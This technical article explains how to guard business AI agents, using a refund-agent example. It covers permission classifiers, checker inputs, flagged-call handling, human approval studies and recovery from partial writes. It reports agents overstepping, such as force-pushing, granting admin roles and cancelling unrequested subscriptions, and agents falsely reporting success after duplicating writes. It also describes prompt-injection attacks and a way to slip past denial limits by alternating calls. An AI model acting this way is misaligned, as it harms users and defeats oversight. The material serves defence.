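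In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it recognized that the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but accepted the user's earlier words, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

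A command can show that a call is dangerous, but whether a vague request covers that call depends on what the user meant. This problem is hard to solve with better wording. If a manager writes "Sort out the double charge for 4471", she clearly permits some remedy, though perhaps not an account credit in place of a refund. Her approval of a refund on Monday also doesn't extend to another on Tuesday. A written task permission helps because the checking model can compare the call with what she agreed to and has less to infer from her phrasing.

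It is also harder to tell what the user authorized when one agent hands work to another. The second agent, or *subagent*, receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does appears authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with the user's actual request and refuse the handoff. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. This second check only adds a warning to the results, since the subagent has already acted.

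Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer study with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. It also describes an incident inside the company in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call. This is encouraging for business use because the classifier caught an error in which role the agent chose, even though assigning a role was the right action.

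Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds. The test is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time in the automatic review mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

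### Where did each value come from?

A general question about authorization can easily pass over a wrong charge number. The checking method that She and colleagues built on their classification of off-task calls, called ProvenanceGuard, looks for the origin of each operand. It checks only tools that change something, as follows:

1. A model judges whether the tool suits the subtask that the agent says it is working on.
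2. A model identifies the operands that should come from the request or from earlier results, and looks for evidence for each. It skips text that the agent is supposed to compose.
3. A model that hasn't seen the proposed call decides whether the request and the results so far support more than one action. If they do, the user has to clarify.

The evidence doesn't have to match the operand exactly. For example, a payment of $1,700 is justified if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The third step hides the proposed call from the model, which might otherwise just find reasons for it.

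She and colleagues compared this method with a plain question about whether the call was misaligned, and with a single prompt that asks about provenance all at once. They used two sets of recorded runs. In the Agent-SafetyBench runs, agents often acted although the request lacked necessary information. WorkBench supplies the correct actions for each task, so a deviation is easy to identify. The table gives averages across eleven models:

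| Test | Plain question | Provenance in one prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, 148 Agent-SafetyBench runs | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misses, 62 WorkBench runs | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| False blocks, 34 Agent-SafetyBench runs | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interruptions, 326 successful WorkBench runs | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The separate steps nearly eliminated misses when the request was incomplete. They helped much less on WorkBench, which has more of the wrong-tool and wrong-operand errors that a refund agent might make. Not all the interruptions in the last row are false blocks, because an agent can guess correctly from an unclear request. The third row has only 34 runs, so its small rise could be due to chance.

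The averages also don't show how results differ between strong and weak models. With the plain question, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the WorkBench errors but interrupted 45.2% of the successful runs. With the separate steps, it missed 7.4% of the errors and interrupted 13.2% of the successful runs. For a model that strong, the method's main benefit on such tasks is fewer interruptions. ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls and about one cent per case, and took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model or 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

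The method's main weakness is that it relies on the agent's account of its own plan. If the agent describes its subtask as "cancel the subscription to prevent another double charge", the cancellation tool fits the subtask. The paper's formal definition also requires the subtask to serve the user's request, but the implementation doesn't check this. The third step might still catch the problem. The paper's evaluation didn't include attacks, so it is unclear what happens when someone plants false evidence in a tool result.

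### Letting fixed rules give the verdict

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, published in September, don't let the checking model give a verdict at all. The model fills in five labels for each call:

- whether the user wants an action or is only talking
- whether the request is clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible
- whether the risk is high or low
- whether the tool directly serves the request, is a prerequisite, merely supports it or doesn't fit
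- whether the request justifies the operands

Ordinary code then applies nine rules in order, and the first one that matches determines whether the call runs. The rules block a call if the user wants no action, if the request is incomprehensible, or if the tool or operands don't fit the request. They also block high-risk calls when the request is ambiguous or when the tool is helpful but not needed. They allow other low-risk calls, and high-risk calls that are needed for a clear request. If the model returns invalid labels, the code blocks the call.

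The paper's main example is also a refund. Alice asks her agent to return Bob's $1,500 overpayment, but a note in her transaction list contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. The tool for sending money fits Alice's request, but Eve's account doesn't, so the code blocks the transfer and returns the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob.

These rules handle an overeager cancellation better than AlignmentCheck's prompt does. If the checking model labels the call to cancel customer 4471's subscription high-risk, the code blocks it, even if the model accepts that canceling would support the manager's request.

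The researchers ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two large open models. With Qwen3-235B, the share of successful attacks fell from 26.5% to zero. With MiniMax-M2.7, it fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, or six cases. In those six, the benchmark had counted attack text in the model's private reasoning, but the model had made no harmful call. The share of tasks completed fell from about 62% to 50% for Qwen and from 63% to 54% for MiniMax. Most of the loss came from open-ended tasks in which outside text can contain instructions the agent should follow. Qwen's completion rate on the GitHub tasks, for example, fell from 69.1% to 19.2%.

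The team also gave the checking model 95 harmful calls directly, with planted text that revealed the labels and rules and told the model how to fill in the labels. The code permitted none of the calls. The planted text changed some labels, most often by lowering the risk label, but it didn't change the labels for the tool and the operands.

A fixed set of rules makes the verdict easier to audit, though not very stable. The researchers repeated 50 checks 20 times each with identical input. MetaPermit's verdict stayed the same every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict itself. Random variation gives an agent that keeps retrying a chance to get through. If a check blocks a bad call 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts succeed at least once with probability

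$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

With direct verdicts, attacks on MiniMax succeeded slightly more often and both models completed fewer tasks. Ma, Hariri and colleagues attribute these differences to the labels and rules, and say they changed only the output format. But the published prompts differ in other ways. MetaPermit's prompt is much longer and includes a warning that tool results may contain injections, which the prompt for direct verdicts lacks. That warning could account for some of the improvement.

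### What the checking model should see

All these designs give the checking model the user's request and the proposed call. They disagree about the rest:

| Design | Agent's explanations | Tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (March version) | No | No |
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | No |
| MetaPermit | No | Yes |
| ProvenanceGuard | Its plan only | Yes |
| Task Shield | Yes | Yes |
| Task Adherence | If the developer sends them | If the developer sends them |

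Chennabasappa and colleagues include the agent's explanations because a hijacked agent often reveals the hijacking in them, for example by writing that it is transferring money because a website told it to. Anthropic removes them because an agent can also argue for a bad call, perhaps by claiming that the user implicitly approved it. When Anthropic added both explanations and tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages and left only the calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

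For a refund agent, leaving its explanations out of the check seems safer. An overeager agent takes an extra step because it judges the step useful, so it will usually have a plausible reason for it. Explanations can also repeat planted text from a tool result, which brings that text back into a check designed to exclude it.

It is harder to decide whether the checking model should receive tool results. Leaving them out keeps the checking model from reading instructions that an attacker has planted there. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send secret settings to an outside address. The checking model can flag this without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets anywhere. But without tool results, the checking model can't tell where a value came from. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent might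 have found the ID in a query or invented it.

In the refund, this affects the most important operand. When the agent proposes to refund charge 9052, the duplicate, a checking model without tool results has only the manager's message, the earlier call that listed March charges, and this:

```
billing.refund(charge = 9052, amount = $240)
```

The amount matches the request, but the model can't determine whether charge 9052 is the duplicate, or even whether it belongs to customer 4471. If the agent proposes refunding 9047, the legitimate charge, the input differs only by a number that the model can't use to distinguish the two charges. It can block both refunds, which prevents the agent from doing its job, or allow both, which doesn't prevent a refund of the wrong charge.

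The model has a better chance of catching the mistake if the agent refunds 9052 and then tries to refund 9047, because the record contains an earlier refund and the manager asked for only one. But the model can't determine whether the earlier refund succeeded, so it might block a valid retry of the same charge after a temporary billing error. Messages are also difficult to check if chat identifies people by number, because the model can't determine whether the agent is writing to the account manager or the customer.

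With the tool results, the model can answer all of these questions. But if the account record includes an email from the customer saying, "Your billing team confirmed that both March charges were wrong. Please refund both," the model has apparent evidence for the second refund. MetaPermit's results are only partly reassuring here, because many of its test attacks tried to do something plainly unrelated to the task, such as paying a stranger, while a customer's false claim about her own bill looks like part of the task.

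A company can get most of the benefit of both designs by choosing which facts the checking model receives. Anthropic's August update is a step toward this. The classifier now gets the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information about whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by adding this kind of context, and its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company.

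For the refund, the orchestrator could fetch a few fields from billing itself and pass them on with the proposed call:

| Field | Charge 9052 | Charge 9047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 4471 | 4471 |
| Month | March | March |
| Amount | $240 | $240 |
| Order on the invoice | Later | Earlier |
| Already refunded | No | No |

It would leave out emails, notes and any description that a customer can edit. It could also pass on the chat recipient's role from the company's staff directory. The checking model can then tell the two charges apart without reading the customer's claim.

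These fields alone don't show which of two identical charges is the duplicate. ProvenanceGuard's third step might find that either refund would satisfy the manager and send the question back to her. The refund permission already requires refunding the later match, so the orchestrator can include that rule in the task description. Better still, ordinary code can compare the charge number with the one the permission requires.

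The checking model handles the calls that code can't judge, such as a note in the agent's own words. The orchestrator can send the model the proposed note and the refund's status from billing, so the model can catch a false claim of a refund without reading anything the customer wrote.

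## Deciding what to do with a flagged call

The builder has to decide what the orchestrator does with a flagged call, because the checking model's flag alone doesn't stop the agent from writing a false account note. The orchestrator can log the flag and let the call through, block the call and tell the agent why, hold the call until a person decides, or end the run. The choice depends on how much damage the call could do and how often flags are wrong.

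### A rule for choosing

The damage a flagged call can do depends mainly on whether staff can reverse it, how many people or records it affects, whether any of those are outside the company, and how much money it moves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate based on similar criteria, with actions sorted by reversibility and impact. The gate blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The paper warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

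For a business agent, the orchestrator could go through these rules in order and apply the first that fits:

1. End the run if the agent seems to be following a planted instruction or has reached its limit of blocked calls.
2. Block the call and return the reason if it breaks the task permission.
3. Ask a person if the call moves money, or if it affects someone outside the company and staff can't fully reverse it.
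4. Log and allow a read of the task's own records, or a change that staff can reverse before anyone relies on it.
5. Block any other call and return the reason.

The table applies the rules to the writes in the refund example. It assumes that the agent words the note and the message itself.

| Flagged write | Can staff reverse it? | Reach | Money | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the duplicate | Partly | One customer | $240 | Ask the manager |
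| Add note | Yes, until someone relies on it | Anyone who opens the account | None | Block and return the reason |
| Message the account manager | No | One employee | None | Block and return the reason |
| Cancel the subscription | Partly | One customer | Future payments | Block, because the permission doesn't allow it |

The first row covers a refund that the permission allows but the checking model still flags. If the agent instead proposes charge 9047 when the permission requires 9052, the orchestrator should block the call without asking the manager, because she might mistakenly approve something that a written rule already forbids.

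None of these writes is safe to log and allow. Staff can delete a false note, but another agent might act on it first. Logging is enough when an agent looks up customer 4471's charges a second time without needing to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents work with drafts and dry runs where possible, which would make more calls safe to log and allow. For example, the note could stay a draft in customer records until the run ends.

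If an agent needs to ask a person about a flagged call, it has to ask before the write. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person and gives them no control.

### How many flags are right

Off-task calls are probably rare, so even an accurate checking model can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 checked calls are off task. This number is an assumption, and a builder should replace it with a count from real runs. With the error rates that Anthropic reported in March for auto mode, 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses, the result is:

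$$9{,}980 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ false flags} \qquad 20 \times 0.83 \approx 17 \text{ correct flags}$$

About three flags in ten are right, and about three off-task calls get through without one. The proportion changes greatly with the assumed number of off-task calls:

| Off-task calls in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 40 | 4% |
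| 20 | 17 | 40 | 29% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The 17% miss rate may be an underestimate for unclear requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because file edits inside a project skip the classifier. If half of the 20 off-task calls went unflagged, there would be 10 correct flags and 40 false ones.

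Ending the run at the first flag would therefore stop about 40 legitimate calls for every 17 off-task ones. Longer runs are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If errors are independent, about 11% of clean 30-call runs would include a false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial by the classifier, but that figure is not directly comparable because it includes correct denials and the sessions vary in length. In the refund, where only the three writes need a check, about 1.2% of clean runs would include a false block.

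### Block and continue

Auto mode handles most flags by blocking the call and letting the agent continue. The call returns a denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent can therefore usually recover from a false block with one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and escalates to the user.

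OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit in Codex, where a separate reviewer interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. If the reviewer takes too long, Codex reports a timeout separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. A refund agent should also hold the call after a timeout and repeat the check, without counting the timeout as a denial.

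Three false blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if errors were independent:

$$0.004^3 \approx \frac{1}{16{,}000{,}000}$$

When a run reaches the limit, probably either the agent is persisting with a bad call or the checking model keeps misreading the same request. Either problem needs a person to resolve it. Repeated misreadings could be fairly common, because a retry usually resembles the call the model just blocked.

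These limits suit long coding sessions better than short business tasks. At a 0.4% false-block rate, an agent would make about 5,000 legitimate calls before false blocks alone brought it to 20 denials, while the refund has only three writes. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the consecutive count, so an agent could alternate bad calls with harmless ones and never reach three. The limit of ten in 50 would eventually stop it, but a refund could have gone through by then. A better rule for the refund agent would be to count blocks separately for each kind of write and bring in the manager at the second block of the same kind.

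Builders should also consider what the agent might do with the reason. If the agent is told only that charge 9047 is off limits, it might offer the customer an account credit for the same amount. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends distinguishing between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. A better message to the refund agent would be "Customer 4471 may receive $240 in total for this task, in any form." The agent may still ignore the message, so the billing system has to enforce the same limit.

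Sometimes nobody is available to answer. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, auto mode ends the process once it reaches the limit. A refund agent working overnight should also stop, but the orchestrator can save the held call and its evidence for the manager and revoke the write token. It should never treat silence as approval. The 30-minute permission will have expired by the time she answers in the morning, so the orchestrator will need a new one. It will also need a fresh list of charges, since a colleague may have refunded the duplicate in the meantime. If the run stopped between two writes, someone will have to resolve the partial write.

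### How well people catch bad calls

Asking a person to review a flagged call only helps if that person rejects the bad calls. Anthropic tested this in the August 2026 study in which auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

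The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved roughly five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Having both the classifier and a tester review every command would have helped very little. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

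Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts, which it considers a sign of habit. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of calls if only 20 in 10,000 were off task. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence that people stop paying attention.

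Anthropic's third comparison uses real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

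The experiment has other limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the study doesn't show whether people or the classifier would be better at catching a refund of the wrong charge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

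People did much better in an independent study of everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

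In a second group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions by itself and sent the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the off-task actions they were asked about. This group blocked the smallest share of off-task actions, about 40%. A company that lets administrators choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for each tool can expect many of them to choose "ask", and should check how people answer the questions.

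Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. A person who sees an offer of travel insurance may decide she wants it, and a manager may be glad to give a customer an account credit. Their approval then adds to the task, which is a problem only if they haven't understood what they are adding.

As a rough illustration, if reviewers approved Yan's 46% of the 17 correctly flagged calls in the earlier calculation, about eight would go through. With the three that the checking model missed, 11 of the 20 off-task calls would run, compared with three if the orchestrator blocked every flagged call. But blocking them all would also stop the 40 legitimate calls the model flagged, at least until the agent found another way. It makes sense to let the agent try to correct a flagged note or message first, and to save the manager's attention for refunds.

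### What the reviewer needs to see

Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much improving the prompt helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request alone doesn't reveal the problem.

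Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact operands | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With operands, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
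| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 bad requests with each prompt. Volunteers who expect half the requests to be bad are also probably more alert than a manager who sees one bad request a month.

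For a refund that the permission can't settle, such as the account credit that billing offers when a card has closed, the prompt could look like this:

```
REQUEST    Refund the duplicate March charge, customer 4471, $240
PROPOSED   Add an account credit of $240
BECAUSE    Billing rejected the refund of charge 9052: card closed
RESULT     Customer pays $240 less on future bills, gets no cash now
UNDO       Staff can remove the credit until the customer uses it
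```

The orchestrator should fill in every line from the manager's message and the billing system, not from what the agent reports. Approval should apply only to the exact call shown, so the manager has to see the call again if any operand changes. She should also be able to correct a value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AWS product that lets a person modify a call's parameters before it runs.

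More information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly changed their accuracy. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects in some than in others. A manager could make the same mistake by confirming that a charge is for $240 without checking whether someone has already refunded the other charge. Where software can check such a fact, it should do so before she sees the prompt.

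### Approving a plan once

Another option is to have a person review the agent's plan. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan shows the whole task at once and comes up less often, so people may read it more carefully. But many rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous steps users caught.

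In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran. In one task, the plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. At most 13% of the participants who could edit that plan got the right result. Editing also tended to make good plans worse. The researchers suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible.

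Even with a high-quality plan, the agent got 235 of 717 cases wrong. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong operand, and almost all the rest involved an invalid call. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors, but a person who approves a plan to "refund the duplicate charge" still can't see which charge number the agent will use.

The agent may also depart from the plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 11.5% of the reports described an agent leaving the expected course, for example by abandoning a plan it had agreed on with the user. Approval therefore has to produce a task permission that the orchestrator and the business systems enforce.

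The timing of the approval matters too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, weighing the time each interruption takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model assumes that the user can correct an error and redo the later steps, but a refund has to be checked before the write, even if a later check would save time.

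For an unusual refund that no template covers, the best time to ask for approval is after the lookups and before the first write. By then, the orchestrator has the charge number and the account manager's name, so the manager can approve the exact refund, note and message on one screen. Her approval permits each of those three writes once, and the agent can finish without asking again unless something changes. A preapproved template covers refunds for routine duplicate charges, so she doesn't need to review them.

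## Keeping records consistent when a chain is stopped

Suppose billing refunds charge 9052 and the checking model then blocks the agent's account note. The refund now appears in billing but not in customer records. This is a *partial write*, in which a chain has updated some systems but not others. Blocking the note may have been right, but a colleague who opens the account tomorrow will find a complaint about a double charge and no sign of a refund. She could easily offer the customer a credit on top of the refund.

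Ordinary failures cause partial writes too. *Building Transactional Workflows Across Non-Transactional APIs*, a post promoting Airbyte's software for agents, describes a workflow that updates a customer database, creates an invoice and notifies the customer on Slack, all in parallel. The invoice call failed after the notification was sent, so the customer received confirmation of an invoice that never existed.

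### Why the services can't undo everything together

Within one database, a programmer can group several changes into a *transaction*, and the database makes either all of them or none. Separate systems can do the same through *two-phase commit*. A coordinator first has every system prepare its change and confirm that it can complete it, then has them all complete their changes or all cancel them.

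This works only if every system offers a "prepare" step, and web services usually don't. Billing either refunds the charge or doesn't, and the result is visible immediately. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no software placed above such services can make their writes all-or-nothing. Some providers offer transactions within their own products. Salesforce, for example, can apply up to 25 operations as a unit if the developer turns on an option that is off by default, but this would cover only the Salesforce records, not the refund.

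### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a weaker guarantee for a different problem. Long transactions were holding on to database resources and delaying shorter ones, so they split a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*. Each step $T_i$ takes effect immediately and has a compensating action $C_i$. If the step after $T_j$ fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, so the sequence is one of these:

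$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can act on its results before the saga finishes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation leaves their later work in place, so the records may differ from what they would have been without the failed saga. For example, when a company reverses a customer's payment, her bank statement still shows both the payment and the reversal.

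Undoing completed steps isn't always right, either. If the account note fails after the refund, following the saga's rule would mean charging customer 4471 another $240, although the company owed her that money. It makes far more sense to get the note written. The Airbyte post calls a step like this refund the *pivot*. Once it succeeds, the remaining steps have to succeed as well, so they must be safe to retry.

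### Checking and ordering the writes

A blocked note is easiest to fix before billing has moved any money. After the lookups, the orchestrator can assemble the refund, the note and the message, and check each as if the ones before it had succeeded. If the note fails the check, the agent can reword it while the records are still consistent. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system built on this idea. The system holds an agent's outside effects, validates them together against the task's authority, and then releases or aborts them. The later steps still need a way to recover, because customer records could go down a minute after the check passes.

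Irreversible writes should come last. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, runs reversible calls immediately but holds emails and similar calls until the rest of the work is settled, and reports them to the agent as queued. In their test, 500 runs failed for reasons such as a tool error or outdated data and should not have sent their emails. Atomix sent none of these emails, while a saga with only compensating actions sent 400. Both systems sent all 500 emails in the runs that should have sent one. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the unwanted emails, so someone has to classify each tool correctly.

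In the refund chain, the message to the account manager goes last because staff can't retract it once she has read it. The refund should probably come before the note, even though a note is easier to undo. A note saying "Refunded" would be false until billing acted. The refund is also the step most likely to fail, perhaps because of a closed card, and if it fails first there is nothing to clean up.

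### Retrying without repeating the effect

When a write times out, the orchestrator can't determine whether the service never received the request, completed it but the reply was lost, or is still working on it. Retrying might apply the write twice, and stopping might leave the task unfinished.

An *idempotency key* solves most of this problem. It is a label attached to a write so that the service can recognize a repeat. In Stripe's version, a second request with the same key and the same values returns the original result without repeating the action. If the values differ, Stripe rejects the request, which catches an agent that changes the amount on a retry. The Airbyte post recommends deriving the key from the run, the step and the tool, never from the model's output. Otherwise, a small change in wording would produce a new key, and the service would treat the retry as a new write.

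Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat a write by mistake. He built six simulated services, including billing, chat-like posts and email, and injected faults into nearly 26,000 runs with nine models. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated a write, first when few services accepted keys and then when every write that needed a key accepted one:

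| Fault | Few keys | Keys available |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded, reply timed out | 9% | 4% |
| Write succeeded, service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request still in progress after a timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Stronger models handled the first fault almost perfectly because they checked for the write before retrying. That check doesn't help while the request is still in progress, because the write isn't visible yet. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees only a success and has no reason to check. Even stronger models therefore need idempotency keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the request was still in progress caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new one for the retry,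 so the orchestrator should attach the keys itself.

Waiting before a retry is a weaker substitute. When requests took a fixed 90 seconds to complete, waiting two minutes prevented nearly all duplicates. When completion times ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16% of runs. Builders should also check their client libraries for automatic retries. In Li's tests, a typical retry setting cut the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated writes before the model received any sign of a failure.

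Li's billing service needs no key for refunds because it can refund a given charge only once. The note and the message have no such protection against duplicates, and neither does a new charge, which the company would have to make to take back a mistaken refund.

### Newer changes and stale reads

An idempotency key lets a system detect a repeat of the same request, but not a colleague doing the same job through a different request. Suppose the agent lists the two March charges and chooses to refund 9052. While it looks up the account manager, a colleague answers the customer's phone call and refunds 9047. The agent's refund also goes through, because 9052 has not been refunded before, and the customer pays nothing for March.

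A *version check* prevents this. Each record has a version number that increases with every change. The agent's write includes the number from when it read the record, and the service rejects the write if that number is out of date. For the refund, the check has to cover both charges, because the choice of 9052 depended on 9047 not having been refunded, and a refund of 9047 would not change the version number of 9052. If billing can't check the whole invoice, the orchestrator should list the charges again just before the refund, which shortens the interval in which a conflicting change could go unnoticed but doesn't remove it.

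Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents that tried to cancel an order or change its address at the same time. With four agents, locking the order during each call still allowed three conflicting writes per run, because the lock didn't cover the time between reading and writing. Version checks allowed none, but they rejected three writes per run, which the agents then had to plan again. For refunds, preventing conflicting writes justifies that extra planning.

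After each write, the orchestrator should read the record back and compare it with what it sent. It should not rely on the agent's own report, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated a write. But some reads are out of date, especially those that use a search index. After a lost reply, agents that checked before retrying still created duplicates 13.4% of the time when the read lagged, compared with 0.8% when it was current. Across all the faults that left a write's outcome unclear, the stronger models made fewer duplicates on services with no way to read back, because they usually asked a person. If a lagging search finds no note on the account, the orchestrator should therefore treat the note's status as unknown rather than missing.

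### A log of each write

To repair a partial write, someone has to know which writes belonged together. The orchestrator can record each one, with its task and key, before sending it. For the refund with the blocked note, using an invented run number, the log would look like this:

```
RUN 8813   refund_duplicate, customer 4471
1  refund charge 9052, $240    key 8813-refund     confirmed
2  add note                    key 8813-note       blocked
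3  message account manager     key 8813-message    not sent
```

If the orchestrator crashes after the first write, it can use the log to find where to continue. It should log the compensating action before each write, since a crash right after the write would otherwise leave no record of how to reverse it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the company later learns that a staff directory entry was wrong, it can then find every message that relied on that entry.

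### Sagas run by agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to language-model agents. The system pairs each booking in a trip with a cancellation, records which bookings depend on which, and uses separate models to validate the results. The published tests cover planning tasks, such as arranging airport pickups around a Thanksgiving dinner. After a flight delay, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the turkey in the oven with nobody home. The tests support checking an agent's plan with a separate model, but they provide little evidence of how well compensation works in live business systems.

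*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes software that handles recovery instead of leaving it to the agent. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then uses a model to find an alternative tool, and finally runs compensating actions that undo the earlier calls in reverse order. In the hardest test, an agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the first two have to be canceled. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. SagaLLM, which the researchers had to modify to get it running, succeeded in one run, and ordinary agents succeeded in none. When the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. The ranking is uncertain with so few runs, but none of these systems is reliable enough to repair payments unsupervised.

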